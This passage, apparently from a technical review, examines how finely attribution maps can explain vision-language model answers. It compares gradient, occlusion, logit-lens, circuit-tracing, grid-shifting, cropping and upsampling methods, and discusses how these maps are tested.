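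Gradients also measure only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a model's score for "red" rises from 0 to 1 as the red share of a label grows from zero to a fifth, and then stays at 1. For a label that is half red, the gradient is zero, although removing all the red would change the answer. Integrated gradients would attribute the full score of 1 to the red, because the method adds up the gradients as the red increases from none to the actual amount. But the result depends on the starting picture, and there may be no obvious neutral choice.

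A finer map can be worse at locating an object. Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of each map's total that fell within the object's exact outline in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, plain pixel gradients scored 30%, and gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image scored 40%. Grad-CAM scored 56%, although its map was only a 14 by 14 grid because it is built from the features of a chosen layer, weighted by their average gradients. A random map would score about 18%. Some of what a map highlights outside the outline may be correct, since a classifier can use the background to recognise an object.

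### Covering parts of the picture

Occlusion makes larger changes than a gradient measures, but at fine resolution it needs many runs of the model. Covering the screenshot one 20-pixel square at a time, without overlap, takes 96 × 54 = 5,184 runs. Moving the square 5 pixels at a time takes about 81,000. RISE instead hides many random parts of the picture at once, repeats this thousands of times, and scores each pixel by how well the model did when that pixel was visible.

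The covered pictures are unlike anything the model normally receives. If a grey square hides the left edge of an 8, the rest may look like a 3. The model's answer then changes partly because the square created new evidence. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how blanked-out regions systematically distort predictions, so a model may misclassify a picture even when the relevant parts are still visible.

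A vision transformer can process an image with patches removed rather than painted over. In examples from *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), transformers still classified such images correctly, while a convolutional network misclassified versions with painted-over regions. Removing patches makes the test fairer, but the smallest region it can remove is still a patch. In a vision-language model that merges blocks of patches, a missing patch would also leave a gap in its block.

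Other methods search for the best mask directly. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) extends one of these, iGOS++, to free-form answers. The extended method searches for a map whose highest-scored pixels lower the answer's score when removed from the image and raise it when restored to a blurred version.

The choice of method can change the conclusion about which regions a model focuses on. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) reports that the iGOS++ study found a rank correlation of −0.20 between its maps and maps of human attention, and concluded that models and people focus on very different regions. Shen's method, which combines attention with gradients, gave a correlation of +0.25. Shen suspects that searching for a mask, as iGOS++ does, favors scattered pixels over whole regions. But the two studies used different models and possibly different questions,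 so the method may not explain the whole difference.

Two accurate methods may highlight different regions because they test for different properties. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) looks for a set of pixels sufficient for the model's prediction. In a photograph with several objects of the same kind, one object may be enough. DAVE measures sensitivity and highlights all of them, because each influences the output.

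### Testing a map

IoU measures how much an explanation overlaps a region that someone has marked, but not whether the model used that region. If a model read a price from a poster instead of the tag on the shelf, a correct explanation would highlight the poster and have an IoU of zero with the tag.

A low IoU can have other causes. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* used a language model to describe features in Gemma 3's encoder and a segmentation model to outline whatever each description named. The outlines had an average IoU of only about 0.21 with the regions where the features were active. The encoder's fine grid did not guarantee a good match, because a wrong description lowers the IoU as much as a misplaced feature does.

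Easier tests can hide poor localization. In the pointing game, a map passes if its highest-scored pixel lies inside a box around the object. Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM passed on every picture with three of their eight classifiers, but the boxes were so large that a random point would pass about 60% of the time. For those three classifiers, only 51% to 60% of the map's total score lay inside the object's exact outline.

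Deletion and insertion tests do not need a marked region. A deletion test removes parts of the picture, starting with the highest-scored, and measures how quickly the answer becomes less likely. An insertion test starts with a blurred or blank picture and restores the parts in the same order. *DEX-AR* (2026) explains that deletion shows whether removing a region harms the answer, while insertion shows whether the region is enough to produce it. If the same price appears on two tags, removing one tag may not change the answer, while restoring one is enough to produce it.

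The usual score is the area under the curve. Suppose the picture has four parts, and the likelihood of the answer, rescaled to run from 1 to 0, falls from 1 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and finally 0 as the parts disappear. The area is

$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac{1+0}{2}+0.4+0.2+0.1\right)=0.3.$$

If a worse map ranks the parts in another order, and removing them in that order lowers the likelihood from 1 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, the area is 0.7. Better maps therefore have lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores. Some studies, including *DEX-AR*, reverse the deletion scale, so a higher score is better. *DEX-AR* measures how surprising the answer becomes.

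The result of a deletion test depends on what replaces the removed pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier and found that their ranking changed with the replacement. It proved that this happens even for a linear model, which multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the products. Replacing a pixel with zero changes the output by the pixel's weight times its value, while adding noise changes it in proportion to the weight alone. Suppose one pixel has a weight of 2 and a value of 1, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 5. Setting them to zero changes the output by 2 and 5 respectively, so the second pixel ranks higher, but with added noise the first does because its weight is larger.

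Rankings in insertion tests were more stable, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from pictures very unlike the classifier's training pictures, while 80% of the deletion score came from fairly natural ones. Existing fill-ins that removed information well also made the pictures less natural, so neither test gives a neutral measure of accuracy.

### Errors larger than a cell

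A token-level map reaches the best possible IoU only if it highlights the right cells. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two of the three methods fail to do so. A model reasoned in words about a picture of a police officer, whose cap was important evidence. Ranked by direct influence alone, the cap's visual token came 164th out of 176. Following the strongest route through the written reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all the routes raised it to 2nd.

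In both of the first two maps, the highest-scored fifth of the picture, about 35 tokens, does not include this part of the cap, and using smaller cells would not change that.

Their method, VTRACE, starts with a table W of how much each token contributes directly to each later one, scaled so that the largest entry is about 1. The product of the table with itself, W², adds up all routes through one token in between, W³ all routes through two, and so on. Because information only flows from earlier to later tokens, the routes have a maximum length, and their sum has a closed form:

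$$W+W^2+W^3+\cdots=(I-W)^{-1}-I.$$

Suppose the cap contributes 0.01 to the answer directly. It also contributes 0.2 to each of five words, including "wearing" and "badge", and each word contributes 0.2 to the answer. Each route through a word then contributes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the five together contribute 0.2, twenty times the direct contribution.

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six sets of questions about pictures, mostly with Qwen3-VL. They blurred or restored the image regions of the visual tokens in 20 groups, starting with the highest-scored, and measured the likelihood of the whole response, including the reasoning. The table gives averages over the six sets for some of the methods.

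| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|:---|---:|---:|
| ReAGent (replaces tokens) | 0.509 | 0.454 |
| Attention rollout | 0.584 | 0.414 |
| AttnLRP (passes the score back through the layers) | 0.585 | 0.376 |
| FlashTrace (follows a limited number of steps) | 0.585 | 0.382 |
| VTRACE | 0.636 | 0.338 |

VTRACE had the best insertion and deletion scores on all six sets. Leaving out the indirect routes, which pass through the reasoning, lowered its insertion score by 0.053 and raised its deletion score by 0.035, so these routes account for much of its advantage. The cap is a single example, but these averages show that other methods often rank visual tokens in a worse order.

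The test is coarser than the cells. With 176 visual tokens, each of the 20 groups contains about nine, so a map that ranks the crucial token first gets the same score as one that ranks it eighth, provided each group contains the same tokens in both maps. The highest-scored cell may therefore not be the right one, even when the map gets a good score.

Shen's results also suggest that attribution methods could improve a lot. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Shen compared attribution maps with maps of where people looked to answer the same questions. After restoring the top 30% of patches, the insertion score was 0.249 for raw attention, 0.424 for GLIMPSE and 0.502 for the human maps. The human maps also did best in the deletion test. People who knew nothing about the model's internals thus predicted the regions it needed better than any of the methods that used its attention and gradients.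 With 5% of patches restored, attention rollout scored −0.089, which means that its top-ranked patches made the original response less likely than a fully blurred picture did.

### Evidence that is present and evidence that is used

Even a map that highlights the right cells may show where a model has information without showing that the model used it. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) separated having information from using it in wrong answers about the colour, material or shape of objects. If a model calls a red traffic light green, its visual tokens may contain no evidence that the light is red, or the model may fail to use the evidence they contain.

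One method applies the logit lens to the visual tokens inside a box around the object, in LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL. At each layer, the output matrix is used to rank every word in the vocabulary, and the score is the share of competing words that rank below the correct one. If "yellow" ranks 120th, "red" 300th, "blue" 80th and "green" 900th, yellow ranks above two of its three competitors and scores 0.67. A small classifier combines the scores from all layers to predict whether the evidence is present. Combined with a check that the model had located the object, the classifier distinguished correct from incorrect attributes with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

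In both models, the visual tokens come before the question and can attend only to earlier tokens. Their hidden vectors, and any logit-lens map of them, are therefore the same whatever the user asks. Such a map can show that a cell contains evidence of redness, but not that the model used that evidence to answer a particular question.

Veikherman and colleagues estimate that the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. To allow for mistakes by the classifier, they also ran it on pictures with noise added to the object. If M = 1 means that the classifier finds the evidence, the share μ of errors with evidence present is at least

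$$\mu\ge1-\frac{P(M=0)}{P(M=0\text{ with noise})}.$$

This assumes that the classifier finds no evidence at least as often when evidence is absent as it does in the noisy pictures. Suppose it finds none in 16% of the errors and in 70% of their noisy versions. Then at most 16/70, or 23%, of the errors can lack evidence, so at least 77% contain it. The reported lower bounds on this share were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

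They then increased the text tokens' attention to the object's region. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which they had detected evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the distinction, because more attention should help mainly when the evidence is present. But about three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, so the evidence may often be in a form that this model cannot easily use. The method also needs a box around the object and a list of possible answers, so it cannot find the relevant region by itself.

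### Following the route from patches to words

Circuit tracing goes further than a heat map by reconstructing the steps between the visual tokens and a word in the answer. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied it to the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. For each layer, they trained a transcoder, a network that approximates the small network inside that layer but uses only a few features from a large dictionary at a time. With the attention weights held fixed, the features' contributions to one another add up. The resulting graph leads from the visual tokens through features to the next word.

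A graph of how a model's features activate one another can distinguish two causes of error that would produce the same heat map. When a picture shows a hand with six fingers and the model answers "five", the map may highlight the hand whether the model miscounted or did not count at all. In the graph for this example, general features for hands strongly activated features for "five" and overwhelmed the features for visual counting.

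Yang and colleagues also tested the routes by changing them. They gave the model a picture of Mars with the text "This is the planet", suppressed the features for Mars, and activated features they had found with a picture of Earth. The model's output changed to Earth-related words. A heat map alone does not test what information the model extracted from a region.

The graphs do not single out smaller regions, though, because they start from the 256 visual tokens that remain after pooling. To find out which part of the picture a token drew on, Yang and colleagues used attention rollout inside the encoder and enlarged the resulting maps to the size of the picture. They report that these maps sometimes failed to locate the relevant region. Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph also does not show why the model attended to one token rather than another. The method is also slow.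 A graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on an H100 graphics processor, computing the activity of about 1,000 features took another 20 hours, and experts had to group the features by hand.

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) used transcoders in the same Gemma model to score image patches for individual caption words. Removing the ten highest-scored patches lowered the word's probability more than removing ten patches chosen with sparse autoencoders.

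They also asked questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" alongside unrelated photographs. The method still ranked some patches highest, but removing them had almost no effect, and the graphs had few connections from the picture to the answer. This check is useful because software often rescales a map so that its highest score is 1, which creates a bright spot even when the picture played no part in the answer.

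Damianos and colleagues also tried to predict hallucinations, answers that do not fit the picture, from the shape of the graphs. A classifier using five properties, such as the length of the routes, reached an area under the curve of 0.68 on 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers, compared with 0.55 for their random baseline. The graphs therefore contain some information about whether an answer fits the picture, but far too little to judge a single answer.

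## Can an explanation be made finer than the token grid?

An attribution map from a single run on a single grid, with one score per visual token, cannot show anything smaller than a cell. Running the model again with the grid shifted or the cells made smaller gives scores for different regions of the image, which software can combine into a finer map. Most ways of doing this change the input, so the finer map may not explain the original answer.

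### Shifting the grid

Suppose a strip of pixels is divided into cells 40 pixels wide, with borders at 0, 40, 80 and so on. If the evidence is a thin mark at pixel 50, an accurate map scores the cell from 40 to 80 as 1 and its neighbours as 0. Shifting the picture by 20 pixels and running the model again puts the borders at 20, 60 and 100 in the original coordinates, so the cell from 20 to 60 scores 1. Only pixels 40 to 60 lie in both cells, so the second run halves the uncertainty.

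The gain depends on how the software combines the two maps. Their average is 1 between pixels 40 and 60, and 0.5 for another 20 pixels on either side. If the display highlights everything at or above half the maximum, the strip is 60 pixels wide, wider than either cell. With many evenly spaced shifts, the average at a distance of d pixels from the mark approaches 1 − d/40. This peaks exactly over the mark but is still 40 pixels wide at half its height. Averaging can therefore place the peak more precisely without shrinking the highlighted region.

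A better approach is to look for a fine map that would produce both coarse maps. The original grid gives 0 for pixels 0 to 40, and the shifted grid gives 0 for pixels 60 to 100. If scores cannot be negative, the whole score must come from pixels 40 to 60.

Morbidelli, Carrera and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Grad-CAM*, applied this idea to an image classifier. They made 99 slightly shifted and rotated copies of each picture, computed a coarse Grad-CAM map for each copy and for the original, and searched for the fine map h that minimises

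$$\frac12\sum_{l}\lVert DA_l h-g_l\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(h)+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert h\rVert^2.$$

Here $g_l$ is the coarse map of copy l, $A_l$ is the shift and rotation of that copy, and D shrinks a fine map to the coarse grid. TV(h) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle but allows sharp edges. The last term keeps the values small.

They then drew a box around the region above 15% of each map's maximum. The localization error was 59.1% with a single map, 59.6% with the average of all 100, and 57.3% with the search. Averaging may not have helped because of the tent, which in the example is 68 pixels wide at 15% of its height. The search lowered the error by less than two points, which is a small improvement for a hundred runs.

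Shifting the image by half a cell horizontally and vertically would require four runs of a vision-language model, and quarter-cell shifts would require sixteen. The method also assumes that a token's score describes its own cell and stays with the content when the image moves. In the experiment by Ro and colleagues, shifting the image by one patch moved SigLIP 2's attention by several patches, far more than the half cell that a second grid could resolve.

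Feature vectors may be steadier than attention. *Upsampling DINOv2 features for unsupervised vision tasks and weakly supervised materials segmentation* (Docherty, Vamvakeros and Cooper, 2024) shifts each picture by one or two pixels, encodes it, enlarges the features to the size of the picture, shifts them back and averages them over all the shifts. The computation grows in proportion to the number of shifts. The paper also tries overlapping patches, with a new 14-pixel patch starting every 4 pixels. This takes more computation because it produces about 12 times as many patches and 150 times as many attention weights. The finer features worked well for outlining cells and materials in microscope images, but some blurring remained, and outlining something is a different task from explaining an answer about it.

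### Averaging rescaled views

*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines several views of a picture in vision-language models. Its method, ERCR, which the researchers have revised since first posting it, builds on the logit lens. The model first describes the picture as usual, which fixes the words to explain. ERCR then runs the model on copies of the picture at 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 times its size and scores every visual token in each copy for a word such as "umbrella". It maps the three sets of scores back onto the original picture, rescales each set to run from 0 to 1, and averages them.

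The other part of ERCR deals with earlier words, whose evidence can show up in the map of a later word. The software computes a map for each earlier word and combines them into a context map C. To set the weights, it compares the 50 most likely next words at each position, and gives more weight to earlier words whose lists have less in common with the list for the target word. If A is the target word's map, the software subtracts as much of C as best fits A:

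$$R=A-\beta C,\qquad \beta=\frac{\langle A,C\rangle}{\langle C,C\rangle}.$$

Suppose three cells have scores A = (4, 2, 0) and the context map is C = (1, 1, 1). Then β = 6/3 = 2 and R = (2, 0, −2). The software sets negative scores to zero, leaving (2, 0, 0), and smooths out isolated peaks. The bright area has shrunk from two cells to one, but each score still describes a whole cell.

Liang and colleagues scored the maps in two ways. For words that name objects, they measured the IoU between the highlighted region and the object's outline. For words such as "the", which should not highlight anything, they measured the share of the picture that stayed below a threshold. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. The table gives the results for Qwen2-VL-2B on captions of COCO photographs.

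| Parts of ERCR used | Object IoU | Words like "the" | Combined score |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 24.82 | 43.34 | 31.57 |
| Averaging views | 25.81 | 63.21 | 36.65 |
| Subtracting context | 27.07 | 91.43 | 41.78 |
| Both | 29.35 | 91.57 | 44.45 |

Averaging raised the combined score by 5.1 points but the object IoU by only one point. Most of the combined gain came from cleaner maps for words that should have no region, since the combined score would still have reached 35.6 if the object IoU had not changed. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaging raised the object IoU by 2.2 points.

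These views could hardly have increased the resolution much, because none of them enlarges the picture. At full size, Qwen2-VL's cells are 28 pixels wide. A cell covers 37 pixels of the original in the 0.75-scale copy and 56 in the half-size copy, so both maps are coarser than the full-size map they are meant to improve. Apart from rounding, every border in the half-size grid coincides with one in the full-size grid, so only the 0.75-scale copy adds new borders, two in every 112 pixels of the original.

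Cell size was probably not the main problem. The cells that a 100-pixel object touches cover about 1.6 times its area, so a map of exactly those cells would have an IoU of about 0.6, twice that of ERCR. Averaging seems to have removed noise that differed between views, which is useful but does not make the map finer.

ERCR also did better in deletion and insertion tests. Covering the 10% of the picture that ERCR scored highest lowered the log-probability of the word by 1.205, compared with 0.942 for TAM, an earlier logit-lens method that also subtracts context. But 10% of a 640 by 480 photograph is about 39 of the model's cells, so the test doesn't measure accuracy within a cell. It also didn't separate the effects of averaging and subtraction. ERCR needs three passes instead of one, but only one has to generate the answer, so the procedure takes just 20% longer than TAM.

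### Enlarging the suspected region

Cropping can shrink the cells much more. With a budget of 280 tokens, each Gemma 4 token covers 87 by 90 pixels of a 1,920 by 1,080 screenshot. If someone crops a 3 by 3 block of cells (262 by 270 pixels) and sends it with the same budget, the model divides it into a 16 by 16 grid. Each cell then covers about 16 by 17 pixels of the original, and a token-level map can separate a digit from the currency sign beside it.

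The crop must contain the evidence, and automatic methods often choose one that doesn't. *InCue* (2026) compared ways of placing a crop window on V\*Bench photographs. Even when the window covered half the picture, the best method captured the target in 83.2% of questions, and a tuned version of the attention-based method by Zhang and colleagues did so in 78.0%. Models are also unreliable when they choose the region themselves. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were given pictures reduced to one-seventeenth of their original pixel count, and the boxes they chose covered the target in only 19% to 62% of questions.

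Attention may also fall on the wrong thing. In *LookWise*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe one picture where the question was about a child but attention fell on an adult who dominated the scene, and another where attention fell on a ladder but missed the wagon that the question also mentioned. They reduced such errors by extracting the object names from the question and asking the model where each object was.

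A crop that contains the right region can still change the answer. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a model was asked what is prohibited when driving on a street and correctly answered "speeding". After it received a crop of a sign reading "SLOW DOWN", it answered "slow down". A map of the second run might well highlight the sign correctly, but it would explain the new answer, not the original one. Cropping only when the model was unsure of its first answer gave 73.10% accuracy on a set of general questions, compared with 71.96% for always cropping. That rule is of little use for explanations, because people want to understand confident answers too.

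Cropping may change which answer is correct. *ZoomGain* (2026), a method for building training data from crops, discards a counting question if the edge of the crop cuts off some of the objects to be counted. Adding "visible" to the question does not help, because the correct count would then differ between the crop and the whole picture.

Keeping the whole picture next to the crop restores the context, but then the map has to cover both copies of the evidence, as with Gemma 3's extra crops. The best enlargement also depends on the content. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, objects kept getting easier to recognise until each side was 6 to 12 times as long as in the first pass, while text stopped getting easier to read at about 4 times and became harder to read when enlarged much further.

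### More tokens for the whole picture

A larger token budget shrinks every cell, so nobody has to guess beforehand where the evidence is. For the screenshot, raising Gemma 4's budget from 280 to 1,120 tokens halves each cell's width and height to about 43 pixels, but the language model then processes four times as many visual tokens. Gemma 4 has no larger setting, so getting smaller cells requires cropping the image.

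When an image is given more tokens, many of them cover parts of the picture that are irrelevant to the question. *Region-Level Policy Optimization for Fine-Grained MLLM Perception* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested how many tokens a model needs to find a region and how many it needs to recognise what is in it, using 238 questions that Qwen3.5-4B answered correctly by first giving a box and then reading the crop. Finding the region worked with three to four times as much compression as reading it did. A coarse grid is therefore often good enough to choose the region, and the extra tokens are more useful inside it.

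Changing the token budget can also change the answer. Gemma 4 does much better on infographics with 1,120 tokens than with 280, so many of its answers must differ. A map made at the larger budget explains the answer the model gives at that budget. If possible, the model should give its original answer at the same budget as the explanation.

### Covering less than a cell

Occlusion can test areas smaller than a cell without changing the grid. Covering a 10-pixel square of the screenshot with a neutral colour changes the visual token for the cell containing it, and may change the model's probability for the answer. Covering the whole screenshot one square at a time takes 192 × 108 = 20,736 runs. If a token-level map has narrowed the search to the block of 3 by 3 cells, 27 × 27 = 729 runs are enough.

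The procedure should score the original answer instead of letting the model write a new one. Shi and colleagues did this to train a small network that chooses crops. For an answer of T tokens, they took the geometric mean P of the token probabilities and converted it into log-odds:

$$P=\exp\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right),\qquad h=\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

A region's contribution is the drop in h when the software covers that region. Suppose the model gives the answer "8" a probability of 0.9, so that h = 2.20. Covering one square lowers the probability to 0.6 and h to 0.41, a contribution of 1.79. Covering another lowers the probability only to 0.88, a contribution of 0.20.

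Such a small drop may mean nothing, since almost any change to a picture shifts the probabilities a little. Shi and colleagues estimated this noise for each question by uncovering two control regions that their network had scored as irrelevant and measuring how much h changed. When they removed this noise margin from their training, average accuracy fell by 1.1 points. They trained towards the correct answer, but to explain an answer, one has to score the one the model gave, even if it was wrong. For small occlusions, one could estimate the noise by covering squares of the same size in irrelevant parts of the picture. If these change h by up to 0.3, a contribution of 0.20 is indistinguishable from noise.

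The covered area can be smaller than a token, but redundancy in the image limits how small it can usefully be. If a digit stays legible when any tenth of it is covered, covering a small square will have no clear effect, even though the model needs the digit as a whole. When several sizes are tested, the smallest one at which covering some area has a clearly larger effect than the controls is a reasonable estimate of the explanation's resolution.

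Scoring the difference between two possible answers, rather than one answer alone, can also make the map more specific. Covering any part of a price tag may make "8" less likely, but only the left edge of the digit distinguishes it from a 3. Scoring the log-probability of "8" minus that of "3" would highlight this edge. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes a similar method for classifiers, Finer-CAM, which explains the difference between a class and its closest alternatives. On photographs of birds and cars, Finer-CAM located the relevant parts better than a map for the class alone.

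### Taking edges from the picture

Learned upsampling produces the sharpest-looking maps. It is usually used to give every pixel a feature vector for tasks such as segmentation, which requires finer detail than the encoder's patches provide. *AnyUp* (Wimmer, Truong and colleagues, 2025) trained a network that does this for any encoder at any resolution, without retraining for each one. *Upsample Anything* (2025) fits its upsampling rule to a single full-resolution picture, then applies it to that picture's coarse features.

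The fine detail comes largely from the picture itself. *AnchorUp* (2026) shows this clearly because it interpolates the features in the ordinary way and learns only a correction, which a small network computes from the input picture. The correction is concentrated on outlines, whiskers and fur, and is nearly flat over the background.

Upsampling an attribution map this way makes the scores follow the visible edges. Suppose a cell with a high score contains half of a white price tag and part of a dark shelf, while the neighbouring cell, with a low score, contains only shelf. A rule that gives similar scores to pixels of similar colour will put the high score on the tag and trace its outline. But the model may have used the part of the shelf in the high-scoring cell, and the map would look the same, because the method never measured which part of the cell mattered.

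IoU does not expose this problem because people draw outlines along the same edges, so upsampling can raise the IoU without adding information about the answer. One check is to upsample the same scores with an unrelated picture as the guide. If the map takes on that picture's outlines, the outlines are not evidence about the model. Another check is to cover the tag and, separately, an equal area of shelf within the same cell, then compare the effects on the original answer.

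### Does the finer map explain the original answer?

Running the model on a shifted, enlarged or cropped picture is a new computation, which may rely on different evidence. If it does, a map of the new run does not explain the original one.

Models are sensitive enough to such changes to make this a serious problem. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) asked ten models 1,000 questions about pictures, then asked them again after placing each picture on a larger white canvas or enlarging it by interpolation. Neither change adds information. With the picture centred on canvases 1.5 to 6 times the original size, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept on average 87% of its correct answers and Llama-3.2-11B kept 72%. When the pictures were enlarged, Qwen3-VL-8B kept only 68%. Many wrong answers also became right, though some of these were probably lucky guesses.

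These changes are much larger than a shift of half a cell, so small shifts should be safer. The position of the patch borders seems to matter less than one might expect. Placing the picture in the top left corner of the canvas keeps the original borders for models that do not resize it, yet Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept no more of its answers that way (86%) than with the picture in the centre. Canvases extended in only one direction harmed most models more than those extended in both, even though they added fewer tokens. Anyone who combines several views should therefore keep the picture's proportions fixed.

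Smaller cells are riskier because they can change which evidence the model can use. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* examined wrong answers that became right with a full-resolution crop, and tested enlarging the same region using only the pixels the model had already received. Even for pictures with one-seventeenth as many pixels as the originals, this corrected 47% to 73% of the errors, while enlarging a random region of the same size corrected 1% to 3%. The information had been in the first input, but the model used it correctly only on a finer grid. A map from the finer grid could therefore highlight a detail that played no part in the original answer.

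One response is to score the original answer in every view and discard views in which it has become unlikely. ERCR uses the word the model wrote for the unscaled picture as the answer in every view, but it does not discard views in which the model would have written something else.

A model can use different parts of an image to reach the same answer. Suppose a shop displays the same price on a large poster and a small tag. On a coarse grid, the model can read only the poster. In an enlarged view, it may read the tag instead, yet the answer and its probability could stay the same.

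Comparing maps across views would catch this case, since the bright spot would move from the poster to the tag. *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods* (2023) compared explanations of 500 photographs under rotation, changes in brightness and other alterations, limiting each to a range that lowered classification performance by 10%. Views can share an error, however, and Liang and colleagues note that averaging preserves any irrelevant pattern that appears in all of them. Another way to check a finer map is to add up its scores inside each original cell and compare the totals with the original map. If the totals differ, the finer map describes different evidence. The division within each cell could still be wrong even if they match, because the original map shows no detail at that scale.

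The best available test of a finer map is to cover parts of the original picture at its original size. If the map points to the left half of a cell, covering that half should lower the score of the original answer more than covering the right half. The grid and the number of tokens stay the same, so the computation is much closer to the original than it is with a crop. The cover still changes the picture and can create misleading evidence of its own, so the test is worth repeating with different colours or a blur. Pixel gradients avoid this problem because they come from the original run, but they measure only the effect of tiny changes.

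### What to report with a map

A reader cannot judge a heatmap without knowing how finely the method measured. The table uses invented results to show what a report might state for the price tag in the screenshot.

| Item | Example |
|:---|:---|
| Model and setting | Gemma 4 31B, budget of 280 tokens |
| Picture size | 1,920 × 1,080, resized to 1,056 × 576 |
| Grid and cell size | 22 × 12 cells, each 87 × 90 original pixels |
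| Method and layer | Logit lens for "8", layer 40 |
| Display | Flat rectangles, no interpolation |
| Test | Covering the top cell lowered the log-odds of "8" by 1.8; covering ten control cells lowered them by at most 0.3 |

The size after resizing matters because the same picture, sent to the same model, can be divided into cells of very different sizes. The layer matters because each layer gives a different map, and there is no standard choice. Shen and colleagues, for example, read attention from layer 22 in Qwen2.5-VL and layer 14 in LLaVA-1.5. Outsiders cannot read the hidden vectors of Claude, GPT or Gemini, so a report on these models would describe how the picture was changed instead of naming a layer, and would give an estimated cell size.

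If the map combines several views, the report should list each view's size, shift and probability of the original answer. If the map uses a crop, the report should state whether the model gave the same answer without it. If the map shows detail smaller than a cell, that detail needs a test at the same scale. The test in the table supports the choice of cell, but it does not show which of the cell's roughly 7,850 pixels the model used.
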